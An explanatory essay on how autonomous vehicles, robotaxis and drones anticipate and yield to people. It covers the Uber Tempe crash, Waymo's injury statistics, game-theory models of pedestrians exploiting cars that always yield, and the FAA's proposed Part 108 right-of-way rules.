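Surprisingly, permanent caution was no safer, possibly because a forecast spread over the whole room gives little information about where the person will be. The result supports adjusting the margin to the individual instead of keeping a fixed worst-case distance from everyone, but the experiment was limited. It used recordings of one walker at a time, who could not react to the quadcopter. A low β also spreads the forecast only over actions that the model includes. In the quadcopter's model people walked or stood still, so someone who broke into a sprint would still be outside the forecast.

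*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) describes a related method for tasks in which a person and a robot control the same device. The robot compares what the person does with a stored set of models and gives each model a probability. In the simplest model, the person ignores the robot, while in others they respond to what they expect it to do. In simulation, the robot's estimates moved towards the correct mixture of models. But the probabilities always add up to 100%, so if the person does something that none of the models covers, the robot still attributes it to one of them.

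### The Uber crash in Tempe

In the crash that preceded Ng's remarks, the software failed to predict something ordinary, a person walking across a road. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself at about 45 mph through Tempe, Arizona. Elaine Herzberg was walking a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet (107 m) away. It hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The abridged NTSB timeline below shows how the software's interpretation of her changed.

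| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software could not assign pedestrians what the NTSB called a "goal of jaywalking". It could have extrapolated a mid-block crossing from the pedestrian's measured speed, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did. Each time it changed her classification, it also discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. The missing assumption about jaywalking was therefore only part of the failure. If the software had kept her earlier positions, it might have detected that something was moving steadily towards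 the car's lane.

The car had enough time to stop. Within Uber's limits on automatic braking, it needed about 42 m to stop from that speed, and it was still 74 m away 3.9 seconds before impact. The software did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, when braking within those limits could no longer prevent the crash. It then held off braking for another second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to deal with real emergencies, but she was looking down towards her phone.

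The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. A lawful crossing might well have saved her, which partly supports Ng's request that pedestrians obey the law. However, Uber's test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. Its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and their training covered this. Such crossings easily meet IEEE's test for reasonably foreseeable behaviour, so Uber should have designed for them.

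Uber fixed much of this without any change in how pedestrians behave. It altered the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes, and to brake hard even when that would only make a collision less severe. Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that this system could have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

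### Waymo's record on city streets

Today's robotaxis handle pedestrians far better. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They were in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had. These figures count every crash in which somebody was hurt, inside or outside the car, regardless of fault.

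| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that US regulators require from every automated-vehicle operator. The figures for human drivers come from police records and traffic counts for the same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most. Police records miss an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, which would still leave a reduction of 74%.

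The comparison has other limits. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, the cities have hardly any snow, and the figures are not adjusted for time of day. The advantage varies by city, from 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco to 65% fewer in Los Angeles, mainly because the human crash rate is much higher in San Francisco. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating its average does not show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver.

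Even so, the pedestrian figure is strong evidence that self-driving cars can be safe without people changing their behaviour. Nobody trained pedestrians in Phoenix or San Francisco to act differently, and Waymo had 7 injury crashes with them where human drivers would have had 93.

Waymo uses simulation to compare its cars with a more demanding standard than the average driver. Waymo (2026) described a virtual human driver called ReD (Reference Driver), which it developed with the Delft University of Technology. ReD represents how a careful and competent person would respond to a dangerous situation, and Waymo compares that response with the response of the software that drives its robotaxis.

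Waymo's earlier model, NIEON, estimated when an unimpaired driver who was watching the hazard would react. ReD also models what the driver does next. The simulated driver starts with beliefs about what other road users intend and revises them as the scene unfolds. Surprise builds up when events depart from those beliefs, and the driver then chooses to brake, swerve or do both. ReD can also represent a driver who slows early to avoid trouble. Because the process is automatic, Waymo could run it on thousands of scenarios.

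A standard like this is useful only if its definition of a competent driver is strict enough, and Waymo has a stake in how strict it is. Waymo has released the research code under a licence that allows academic benchmarking but not commercial use, so outside researchers can at least check how the model behaves.

### Injuries from sudden braking

Waymo's record is weakest on front-to-rear crashes, which account for nearly half of its injury crashes and show a much smaller reduction than other types. The totals do not distinguish crashes in which a Waymo hit the car ahead from those in which it was hit from behind. But when a car brakes suddenly for a pedestrian, it depends on the driver behind to react, even if it predicted the pedestrian's movements correctly.

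Sudden braking can hurt people even without a collision. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026), citing workplace-safety data reported by TechCrunch, says that test drivers for Waymo and for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, suffered at least 24 injuries from unexpected braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. One Waymo braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work. A Chinese report on the same data, 凤凰网's *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026), counts 16 of the injuries at Waymo's driving contractor and up to 8 at Zoox. Neither report gives the miles driven, so they don't show how common such injuries are.

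The car that braked for the children may have been right to do so. False alarms are harder to justify, but a cautious machine cannot avoid them all. Suppose a car brakes hard whenever the chance of a collision reaches 1%. Even if its forecasts are accurate, 99 out of every 100 stops at that threshold will prove unnecessary. Raising the threshold would spare passengers and test drivers some of those stops, but the car would brake too late for some of the people who do step out. Uber's one-second delay was an extreme attempt to avoid false alarms. Better sensing and earlier, gentler braking can reduce both unnecessary stops and late ones.

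Zoox's history suggests that this is difficult in practice. US regulators opened an investigation in 2024 after two Zoox test cars braked suddenly and motorcyclists hit them from behind. According to 凤凰网, Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025, and the regulators closed the case after accepting that a software update had solved the problem. Yet Richman recounts that Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch the cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, often because the system had wrongly detected something in the road. One employee said the whole system sometimes shuts down and brakes abruptly even at high speed, in which case the fallback is itself a hazard.

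### Situations that testing misses

Stopping is also a poor fallback in some places. Richman mentions robotaxis that interfered with active crime scenes, and an incident involving a Waymo and light-rail tracks in Phoenix. A stopped car may get in the way of the police, and on a railway it could be hit by a train. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the company's cars keep encountering situations they have no set response for as it expands to more cities. Waymo can still have a low injury rate, because a car can handle a situation badly without hurting anyone.

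Developers of automated vehicles use simulators to test rare situations, but a test is less useful if its simulated people don't behave like real ones. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) checked earlier pedestrian models against ten crossing behaviours documented in previous studies. None of the models reproduced more than four.

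The standard simulated pedestrian in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, can hesitate at the kerb, abandon a crossing and cross all the lanes in one go. It does not grow impatient and accept a smaller gap after a long wait, as real pedestrians do. It also does not judge a gap by how soon a car will arrive, take a slowing car as a sign that the driver is giving way, or cross a busy road lane by lane. When a car gets too close, it does not suddenly run or step back as people do, which is the sort of movement that makes a forecast wrong.

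Wang and colleagues trained a replacement pedestrian by trial and error in the CARLA driving simulator. It estimates distances imperfectly and considers only the two nearest cars in each lane. Every 0.3 seconds it chooses to stop, walk, run or step back, and its movements lag behind its choices as a person's would. It earns points for getting across and loses three times as many for being hit. All ten behaviours emerged from training without being programmed in. Cars hit the new pedestrian in 7.5% of trials, compared with 23.3% for CARLA's standard walker. Both rates are far above those on real streets, so the model is better suited to exposing weaknesses in a car's responses than to estimating how many people the car would injure.

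The new model still covers only people who cross at a crosswalk, and it ignores traffic lights. Wang and colleagues write that it also does not yet fully represent groups of pedestrians, where people are looking, people hidden behind other objects, or jaywalking. A developer who tested a car only against this model would never test it against someone crossing outside a crosswalk, as Herzberg did.

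## What people do once they know the machine will yield

People learn how the machines around them behave. A pedestrian who has seen a dozen robotaxis stop for her may step out a little sooner in front of the next one. The main objection to making machines as tolerant as possible is that the better a car copes with pushy or careless people, the less they risk by behaving that way.

### Crosswalk chicken

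In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Adam Millard-Ball, then a researcher at the University of California, Santa Cruz, compared crosswalks to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Today the pedestrian usually yields, even when she has the right of way, because she would be hurt far worse in a collision and the driver might be drunk or inattentive. A self-driving car, he argued, will be neither and will obey the law, so she can cross "with impunity" as long as it has room to brake.

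Millard-Ball predicted that people would cross wherever they like and children would play basketball on residential streets. He also predicted that automated cars would be slow in dense city centres, so some people would walk or cycle instead. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him describing the passenger's view as "a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

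A simple version of the game shows why a small change in the car's behaviour matters so much. Suppose whichever side yields loses T seconds, and a collision is as bad for either side as losing U seconds.

| | Car yields | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian yields | Both lose T | Pedestrian loses T |
| Pedestrian goes | Car loses T | Both lose U |

If the car goes with probability q, a pedestrian who goes loses qU on average and one who yields loses T, so going is better whenever q is below T/U. In the mixed equilibrium, each side goes with probability T/U, which leaves the other nothing to gain by switching.

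If yielding delays a pedestrian by 5 seconds and a collision is as bad for her as losing 5 million seconds (about two months), she does better to go only when the chance that the car will fail to stop is below one in a million. She therefore waits if one human driver in 10,000 would fail to stop, since going would lose her 500 seconds on average. With automated cars, if only one in 10 million would fail to stop, the average loss falls to half a second and she goes. Against a car that never goes first, going is always her best reply. She still has to leave the car room to stop, so people who take advantage of such cars could slow traffic a great deal without many of them getting hurt.

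Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, modelled a cyclist at a crossing who can tell automated cars from human-driven ones. In their mixed equilibrium, human drivers fail to stop about 3% of the time, which is enough to make the cyclist give way 94% of the time. An automated car does best to stop whatever the cyclist does, so the cyclist always rides on, unless there is a fine for crossing out of turn, in which case the cyclist gives way. Without the fine, collisions in their simulation became rarer as the share of automated cars rose, even though cyclists gave way less often. Michieli and Badia chose the payoffs themselves, so their percentages are not forecasts for a real street.

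### A threat that the car rarely carries out

In the simple game each side makes one choice, but on a street people watch each other approach and adjust their speed. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models this as a series of small games called Sequential Chicken. A pedestrian and a car move along paths divided into squares, towards the point where the paths cross. On each turn, both choose at the same moment whether to advance one square (slow) or two (fast). Neither can stop, steer or signal. Slowing down loses time, and a collision carries a penalty of U.

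Write v(y, x) for what the two players can expect when the car is y squares from the crossing point and the pedestrian is x squares away. Then

v(y, x) = the equilibrium value of this game:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| Car slow | v(y−1, x−1) | v(y−1, x−2) |
| Car fast | v(y−2, x−1) | v(y−2, x−2) |

Each entry is the value of the position those two choices lead to. The formula is recursive because each value depends on the values of later positions. The final outcomes are known (the players either get across or collide), so a computer can start there and work backwards.

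In the model, the players collide if both are on square 0 or 1. If both are two squares away, they will collide whatever they do. If both are three squares away, they must choose different speeds to avoid a collision. If both go fast, they land on square 1 together, and if both go slow, they collide on the next turn. Each therefore slows down with a probability of about one half. Further back, the other player still has time to give way, so each is less willing to lose time by slowing. Once one slows and the other does not, the faster one passes first.

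In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, Camara and Fox (2022) model two road users approaching each other. The chance that one of them has yielded rises as they get closer but never quite reaches 100%. Camara and Fox call the remaining chance of a collision a "credible threat". A car that always yields can end up with the freezing robot problem, because every pedestrian goes first. A car that follows the model's strategy occasionally refuses to yield, and this persuades some pedestrians to let it through. The side with less to lose from a crash gets through more often. Camara and Fox suggest that this can make a heavy SUV a rational purchase for a driver in a hurry.

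### An experiment with a real vehicle

Researchers had already tested the model without a vehicle. In an experiment that Camara and Fox describe, pairs of people walked towards each other in a laboratory and behaved as if a collision were no worse than losing about 3 seconds. In virtual reality, people facing a simulated car would give up almost any amount of time to avoid being hit.

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, April 2026) reported the first test with a real automated vehicle. It carried one person and had a top speed of 0.2 m/s, less than half a mile an hour. Twenty-seven volunteers each crossed its path 20 times. To match the vehicle's pace, they had to put a foot on every floor tile, which cut their walking speed to less than a third of normal. They were told that the vehicle would sometimes let them pass and sometimes try to pass first, as a human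 driver would.

Whenever the vehicle and the volunteer were on course to meet, the vehicle's software used the model every half second to choose either full speed or half speed. The person on board held down a switch, and releasing it stopped the vehicle at once. If they released it, the crossing counted as a failure and the volunteer as "dead".

The vehicle recorded 5,773 states, of which 572 were conflicts, meaning that the vehicle and a pedestrian would collide if neither changed speed. The pedestrian won 57% of these and the vehicle 43%. Almost no pedestrians had yielded 4 m from the meeting point, but if the vehicle did not give way, nearly all had yielded by the time they reached that point. The model fitted this pattern best with a collision penalty of 3 seconds.

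That figure is a poor guide to ordinary traffic, because a bump at 0.2 m/s would hardly hurt and the volunteers knew that somebody was ready to stop the vehicle. Soni and Fox expect people to value avoiding a real collision at something closer to millions of seconds. They also point out that the model treats a near miss within the same square as a collision, so the 3 seconds may partly measure the discomfort of a vehicle coming too close.

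The 57% is also hard to interpret. The experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss, to produce as many close contests as possible. This pushes the result towards an even split, so the figure does not show who would win on a street. The experiment also did not include a vehicle that always yielded, so it shows how people respond to a machine that competes for space, but not whether they would take advantage of one that doesn't.

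The best evidence on that question came from three emergency stops in 540 planned crossings. All the volunteers involved said they had been deliberately testing the person at the switch, and that they would not have been so aggressive without this safeguard. This is the behaviour Millard-Ball predicted, with people taking more risks because they trust a safety feature. But three stops is a small number, and the setting encouraged people to experiment.

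### Stories and measurements from the road

Some people say openly that they take advantage of robotaxis. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* describes a TikTok video in which driver Riley Rojas says she goes first at stop signs when it is a Waymo's turn, because she knows it will stop. In September 2026 Carscoops' *PSA* reported on a video of a man who hid behind a pole and jumped into the road in front of a Tesla Cybercab, then made two similar attempts. The car stopped each time, and a Jeep stuck behind it had to change lanes.

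These stories show that it happens, but not how often. Drivers also cut each other off, so the useful comparison is between how people treat automated cars and how they treat human drivers.

There is some evidence that drivers behave differently toward autonomous cars than toward human-driven ones. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses recordings that Waymo's cars made in traffic to compare 706 cases of a driver cutting in front of a Waymo with 3,172 of a driver cutting in front of a nearby human-driven car.

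| | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

Drivers merging in front of Waymos typically left about 2 m less room than they left human drivers, though they left gaps under 5 m less often. Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may be exploiting a car they know will yield, or they may have correctly judged that a Waymo brakes reliably, so a smaller gap is safe enough. Recordings of movement can't show which is right. The merging car was also typically 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, so the gap would often have been widening.

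There are other reasons for caution. Waymo's cars keep longer gaps than human drivers do, which may itself affect where people merge. The dataset dates from 2021, when robotaxis were much rarer. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compared the dataset with separate recordings from Phoenix and concluded that models based on it alone may underestimate how varied and risky real driving is.

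*The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect some exploitation whenever a car is more cautious than the average driver. Suppose people will cut in front of a human driver if the gap is at least 10 m, but need only 8 m in front of an automated car. Every gap between 8 m and 10 m then allows a cut-in that a human driver would not have faced. The model assumes that gaps follow an exponential distribution. If they average 20 m, the share between 8 m and 10 m is

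e^(−8/20) − e^(−10/20) = 6.4%

The proof guarantees only that this share is above zero. If people treated the two kinds of car almost alike, it would be tiny.

In a driving-simulator study, *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) found that people drove differently depending on whether an automated car yielded, refused to yield or responded to them. A car's reputation may matter as well as its behaviour. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews field research in which drivers merged abruptly in front of automated cars, and cites an objection that such reactions depend on how much drivers trust the technology.

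Pedestrians, by contrast, seem to be more careful around automated cars. In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined dangerous encounters recorded in six US cities, 411 with automated test cars and 2,404 with human-driven cars. Pedestrians reacted sooner to the test cars and walked more slowly near them, averaging 1.08 m/s compared with 1.28 m/s near human-driven cars. In a much larger set of encounters simulated from the recordings, pedestrians also yielded more often to automated cars.

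This evidence against Millard-Ball's prediction is not very strong. The test cars carried conspicuous sensors and most people had probably seen few such cars, so people's caution may fade with experience. The study also selected encounters in which a collision was only seconds away, so its data might never include a person who calmly steps out 40 m in front of a car, confident that it will stop.

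Ordinary crossings would be a better test, but there is little data on them. Al-Haideri and Farooq (2026), in *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset*, followed 137 people who crossed in front of automated cars in Boston and Singapore. The study did not include human-driven cars for comparison, and its model correctly predicted whether someone would speed up or slow down only 58% of the time.

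Survey results are mixed on whether people take more risks around automated cars. *Wait or cross?* (2026) cites an Australian survey of 493 people, who were more willing to make a risky crossing in front of an automated car than a human-driven one. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), only 0.65% of respondents said they would cross immediately in front of a driverless vehicle with no external display, and 41% would wait for it to stop. People may not act the way they say they would in a survey.

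Drivers probably push in a little closer on automated cars, but nobody has shown that pedestrians as a group exploit them. UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* quotes Millard-Ball as saying that he wanted to step in front of an automated car but had not, because he would "always see them a bit too late".

His prediction was also about cities where most cars drive themselves, and no city has reached that point. A pedestrian who trusts a Waymo to stop may still have to cross a second lane in front of a human driver. Researchers writing in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International warn that differences in how the two kinds of car behave could cause more crashes during the transition.

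### Waymo's assertive driving

Waymo has already made its cars less deferential. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) quoted Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, who said the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He called this "really necessary" for expanding in San Francisco because the city gets so busy, and said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. He said a Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross a double yellow line to get round it, as a human driver would.

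Ludwick explained the change in terms of traffic flow. The comparison of the cars to a nice guy who is tired of being taken advantage of is Bindley's. The change is therefore good evidence that too much caution causes problems in traffic, but much weaker evidence that people had been exploiting that caution.

Witnesses described the new driving style. One man said a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front. Another Waymo set off from a four-way stop with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn. Police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn. Ludwick would not comment on particular incidents.

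Some of this assertiveness threatens no one. A car that waits for a pedestrian and then leaves promptly loses less time by yielding but is no more likely to hit her. In the simple game, T is smaller for the car and q is still zero. Breaking traffic rules is different because other people rely on those rules to predict what the car will do.

Waymo's published safety record gives no sign that the change made its cars much more dangerous. The company put its rate of serious-injury crashes at 91% below that of human drivers at the time of Bindley's report, and at 95% below by mid-2026. These figures are cumulative, so a recent deterioration could be hard to see in them. Complaints about timidity continued after the change. In May 2026, Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* included reports of cars that froze or overreacted to minor obstacles.

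A machine that yields too much can also put off its users. *Anti-bullying Adaptive Cruise Control* (2024) looks at the system in ordinary cars that keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. When someone cuts in very close, the system brakes hard and gives up the space, and drivers respond by switching it off about 40% of the time. The paper proposes a version that defends the car's right of way.

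### Discomfort instead of danger

If yielding every time invites exploitation, a company could program its cars to occasionally refuse to yield, as the original Sequential Chicken model recommends. Camara and Fox, who helped create the model, call this "undesirable and unethical" when it means the car will sometimes hit someone. The programmers would have decided in advance to accept such collisions, so Camara and Fox warn that the law might regard a resulting death as premeditated, and therefore as murder rather than manslaughter.

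Pedestrians give way to human drivers because those drivers might hit them. But a driver who fails to stop has usually made a mistake, whereas a threat programmed into robotaxis would be company policy across the whole fleet. If 4,000 robotaxis each contested 20 crossings a day, and each contest had a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a collision, the fleet would have about 29 avoidable collisions a year. For comparison, Waymo's cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians in their first 271 million driverless miles. A bluff wouldn't work for long either, because people would notice that the cars always stopped.

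Camara and Fox's alternative is to replace a rare, severe harm with a frequent, mild one. Most people dislike it when a vehicle comes too close, so a car could discourage them from pushing in by approaching more closely while remaining able to stop. Camara and Fox define a "trust zone", in which the pedestrian can no longer get out of the way but the car can still brake. If the car's speed is v, its inner edge is the car's stopping distance and its outer edge is how far the car travels while the pedestrian reacts and walks clear:

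inner edge = v × t_c + v² / (2b)

outer edge = v × t_p + v × w / u

Here t_c and t_p are the reaction times of the car and the pedestrian, b is the car's braking rate, w is its width and u is the pedestrian's walking speed. A car moving at 4 m/s (9 mph) that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 3.6 m to stop. A pedestrian who reacts in 1 second and walks at 1.4 m/s can clear its 2 m width in time only if the car is at least 9.7 m away. Between those distances her safety depends on the car, which can still stop in time, though she may well feel uneasy.

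This is much better than a real risk of collision, but it puts pressure on the wrong people. For somebody who walks at half that speed, the outer edge is 15.4 m away, so an older person or someone on crutches has to rely on the car for longer. The man who jumped out at the Cybercab probably would not have been bothered. The method also leaves less room for error if the car doesn't detect the person correctly or its brakes fail.

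A sound is safer. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) describes a delivery robot on city streets that honks or asks people to move when they block its path, but does not do this for dogs, banners or other robots. Camara and Fox also mention proposals to spray obstructive pedestrians with water or to shame them publicly with a horn.

It is unclear whether the law would allow a machine to make people uncomfortable on purpose. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission held a consultation on self-driving vehicles and received 178 responses. According to Highways Magazine, one sample question was whether such vehicles should ever "edge through" pedestrians. Camara and Fox compare deliberate discomfort with Facebook's experiment of showing some users negative news stories without their consent, which drew wide criticism when it became public in 2014.

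### Freer walking as a benefit

A pedestrian who goes first has not necessarily done anything wrong. At a marked crosswalk she may already have the right of way, and if she gives it up today, it is because drivers are dangerous. A car that reliably stops lets her use that right. Her crossing is quite different from Rojas taking another car's turn at a stop sign, or from a man jumping out from behind a pole, although all three would count as wins against the car in a game of chicken.

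Millard-Ball thought that letting people walk more freely could be good for cities. He suggested that planners could create more pedestrian streets and have cars drop people off at the edges of commercial districts. Alternatively, they could keep traffic from slowing down by using fences, fewer crosswalks and stricter enforcement. His model predicts who will give way but doesn't establish which kind of city people should want.

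Always yielding to pedestrians probably makes good sense on a quiet residential street, but it could work badly on a busy bus route. Suppose a woman saves 10 seconds by crossing at once, and a car with one passenger has to wait 10 seconds for her. The passenger loses as much time as she saves, and she also gets a more pleasant walk. If she holds up an automated bus with 40 people on board for the same time, they lose 400 seconds between them. A steady stream of people crossing one at a time could hold up the bus for much longer, even though each saves only a few seconds.

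## Making people detectable: transponders, beacons and vests

A machine can give way to a person, or compete with her for a gap, only after detecting her. Cameras and lidar cannot see through a parked van, and a small drone may be too light to carry sensors that can detect a distant glider. People can make themselves easier to detect by carrying a radio that broadcasts their position, which aviation regulators call electronic conspicuity. Aviation has taken this practice furthest. The US government has proposed that pilots who do not broadcast their position should usually give way to drones.

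### What a transmitter tells a drone

Most equipped aircraft use ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast). According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), ADS-B Out equipment takes an aircraft's position from GPS and broadcasts it at least once a second, along with its altitude and speed. Radar updates a position only every 5 to 12 seconds. A drone operator picks up the broadcasts with an ADS-B In receiver, either on the drone or on the ground. The operator or software on the drone then steers the drone out of the way.

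One drone company told GAO that its drones detect broadcasting aircraft from a few miles away. Suppose a light aeroplane at 144 mph and a drone at 100 mph are flying straight at each other. When they are three miles apart, the drone has 44 seconds to move. Nassif (2024), a scientist at the US Department of Transportation, calculates in *Electronic Conspicuity* that if the pilot has to avoid the drone instead, she must spot it from at least 4,400 feet away, a distance the two aircraft would close in about 12 seconds. Nassif cites a study from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University estimating that she would have less than a 10% chance of spotting even a large drone in time, and almost no chance with a small one.

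A drone can detect a crewed aircraft that is broadcasting, but the absence of a signal is harder to interpret. Suppose a crewed aircraft is within range of a drone 1% of the time, and 90% of crewed aircraft broadcast. If the drone receives no signal, the chance that one is nearby falls from 1% to about 0.1%. That is good evidence that no crewed aircraft is nearby, and an operator might reasonably act on it, but doing so doesn't protect a pilot who is nearby and not broadcasting.

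### The proposed US rule

Under current US rules, small commercial drones have to yield to every other aircraft and stay within their operator's sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive the second requirement, and by December 2025 it had approved more than 1,000 such waivers, most of them for operators using ADS-B In. In August 2025 it proposed a set of rules, Part 108, that would make flights beyond the operator's sight routine at low altitude. According to FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a follow-up notice, a Part 108 drone would have presumptive right of way over a crewed aircraft unless that aircraft was

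- broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative;
- in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busy airports;
- taking off or landing at an airport or heliport; or
- over a Category 5 area, the most densely populated kind.

Drones would also need to be able to detect aircraft that do not broadcast, but only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas. A crop-duster pilot working over open farmland without a transmitter would therefore have to avoid drones that she could hardly see and that might be unable to detect her.

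She could not pick them up by radio either, because the proposal would prohibit drones from transmitting ADS-B Out. Critics called this a "one-way visibility gap", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The ban is meant to prevent radio congestion. FAA officials told GAO that large numbers of drones could saturate the frequencies that crewed aircraft use, and the agency had forecast more than a million commercial drones in the US by the end of 2025. Drones do broadcast a separate signal called Remote ID, but its range varies widely between units and the FAA did not design it for pilots.

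The FAA considered requiring every crewed aircraft below 500 feet to carry ADS-B Out but "decided that was not tenable" because of the cost and burden, according to AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*. It plans instead to set requirements for a cheap portable transmitter that pilots could use solely to keep their right of way. The proposal would not legally require pilots to broadcast, but for those who often fly low, it would work much like a requirement to be detectable.

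The proposal drew about 3,100 comments, and more than half discussed right of way. On 28 January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period for two weeks with seven questions about transmitters, including whether the devices could keep a pilot anonymous and warn her when they stopped working.

Congress had given the FAA 16 months from publication to issue a final rule, which set a deadline of 7 December 2026. On 3 December, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the White House's regulatory review office was still reviewing the final rule, which it had held since 10 July. After the second round of comments, Ambrose had predicted in *Rulemaking Watch* that the FAA would probably reaffirm crewed aircraft's right of way, at least in low airspace they share with drones.

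### Who should avoid whom

Pilots' groups object most strongly to the change in right of way. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2025) points out that the existing right-of-way rules depend on how well an aircraft can manoeuvre. Many drones can stop in mid-air or turn abruptly, but a balloon can do neither. AOPA would accept a few exceptions, such as for a drone hovering to inspect a structure. It and nine other groups signed a joint statement asking for crewed aircraft to have right of way in all airspace and for drones to detect all crewed aircraft, including those that don't broadcast.

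Drone companies reply that a small machine has difficulty detecting aircraft that don't broadcast their position. Extra sensors shorten its flights and add weight, so it does more damage if it hits something. People in the field told GAO that cameras have trouble telling aircraft from birds, microphones pick up wind and motorway noise, and ground radar can have a short range and is hard to move. Wing, Alphabet's drone-delivery company, said the proposed requirements to detect non-broadcasting aircraft around busy airports and over some dense areas "are not supported by evidence", according to AVweb's *Industry Groups Weigh In on FAA BVLOS Rulemaking*.

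Amazon Prime Air disagrees with Wing and wants every Part 108 drone to detect aircraft for itself, because human error and faulty equipment "will cause EC [electronic conspicuity] systems to fail even when properly installed". Its drones also have to avoid birds and kites, which carry no transmitters. Amazon has a commercial interest, since its drones already have a detection system and a requirement would cost it less than it would cost a rival that has to develop one. Its argument is still good, though detection systems can presumably fail too. AOPA noted that two Amazon drones had crashed into the same crane boom in Arizona within minutes of each other in October 2025, but declined to speculate about the cause.

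The FAA's proposal makes some sense, because a drone cannot yield to an aircraft it hasn't detected, and ordering it to yield achieves nothing unless it also carries better sensors. But a pilot cannot yield to a drone she hasn't seen either, and it is much easier to improve a drone's sensors than a pilot's eyesight. The threat of losing right of way might persuade more pilots to buy transmitters, but it does nothing to prevent a collision with a pilot who is flying without one.

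It would be better to decide separately who must broadcast and who must give way. The Commercial Drone Alliance, a trade group, wants all crewed aircraft below 500 feet to broadcast, and drones to keep yielding to those that do. NBAA, which represents business aviation, argued that if every aircraft shared its position, drones could "simply detect and avoid all other aircraft" and the right-of-way rules would not have to change. Under both approaches, pilots would carry a device and drones would do the manoeuvring. The Small UAV Coalition, another drone group, is closer to the FAA and would let crewed aircraft below 500 feet keep priority only if they broadcast.

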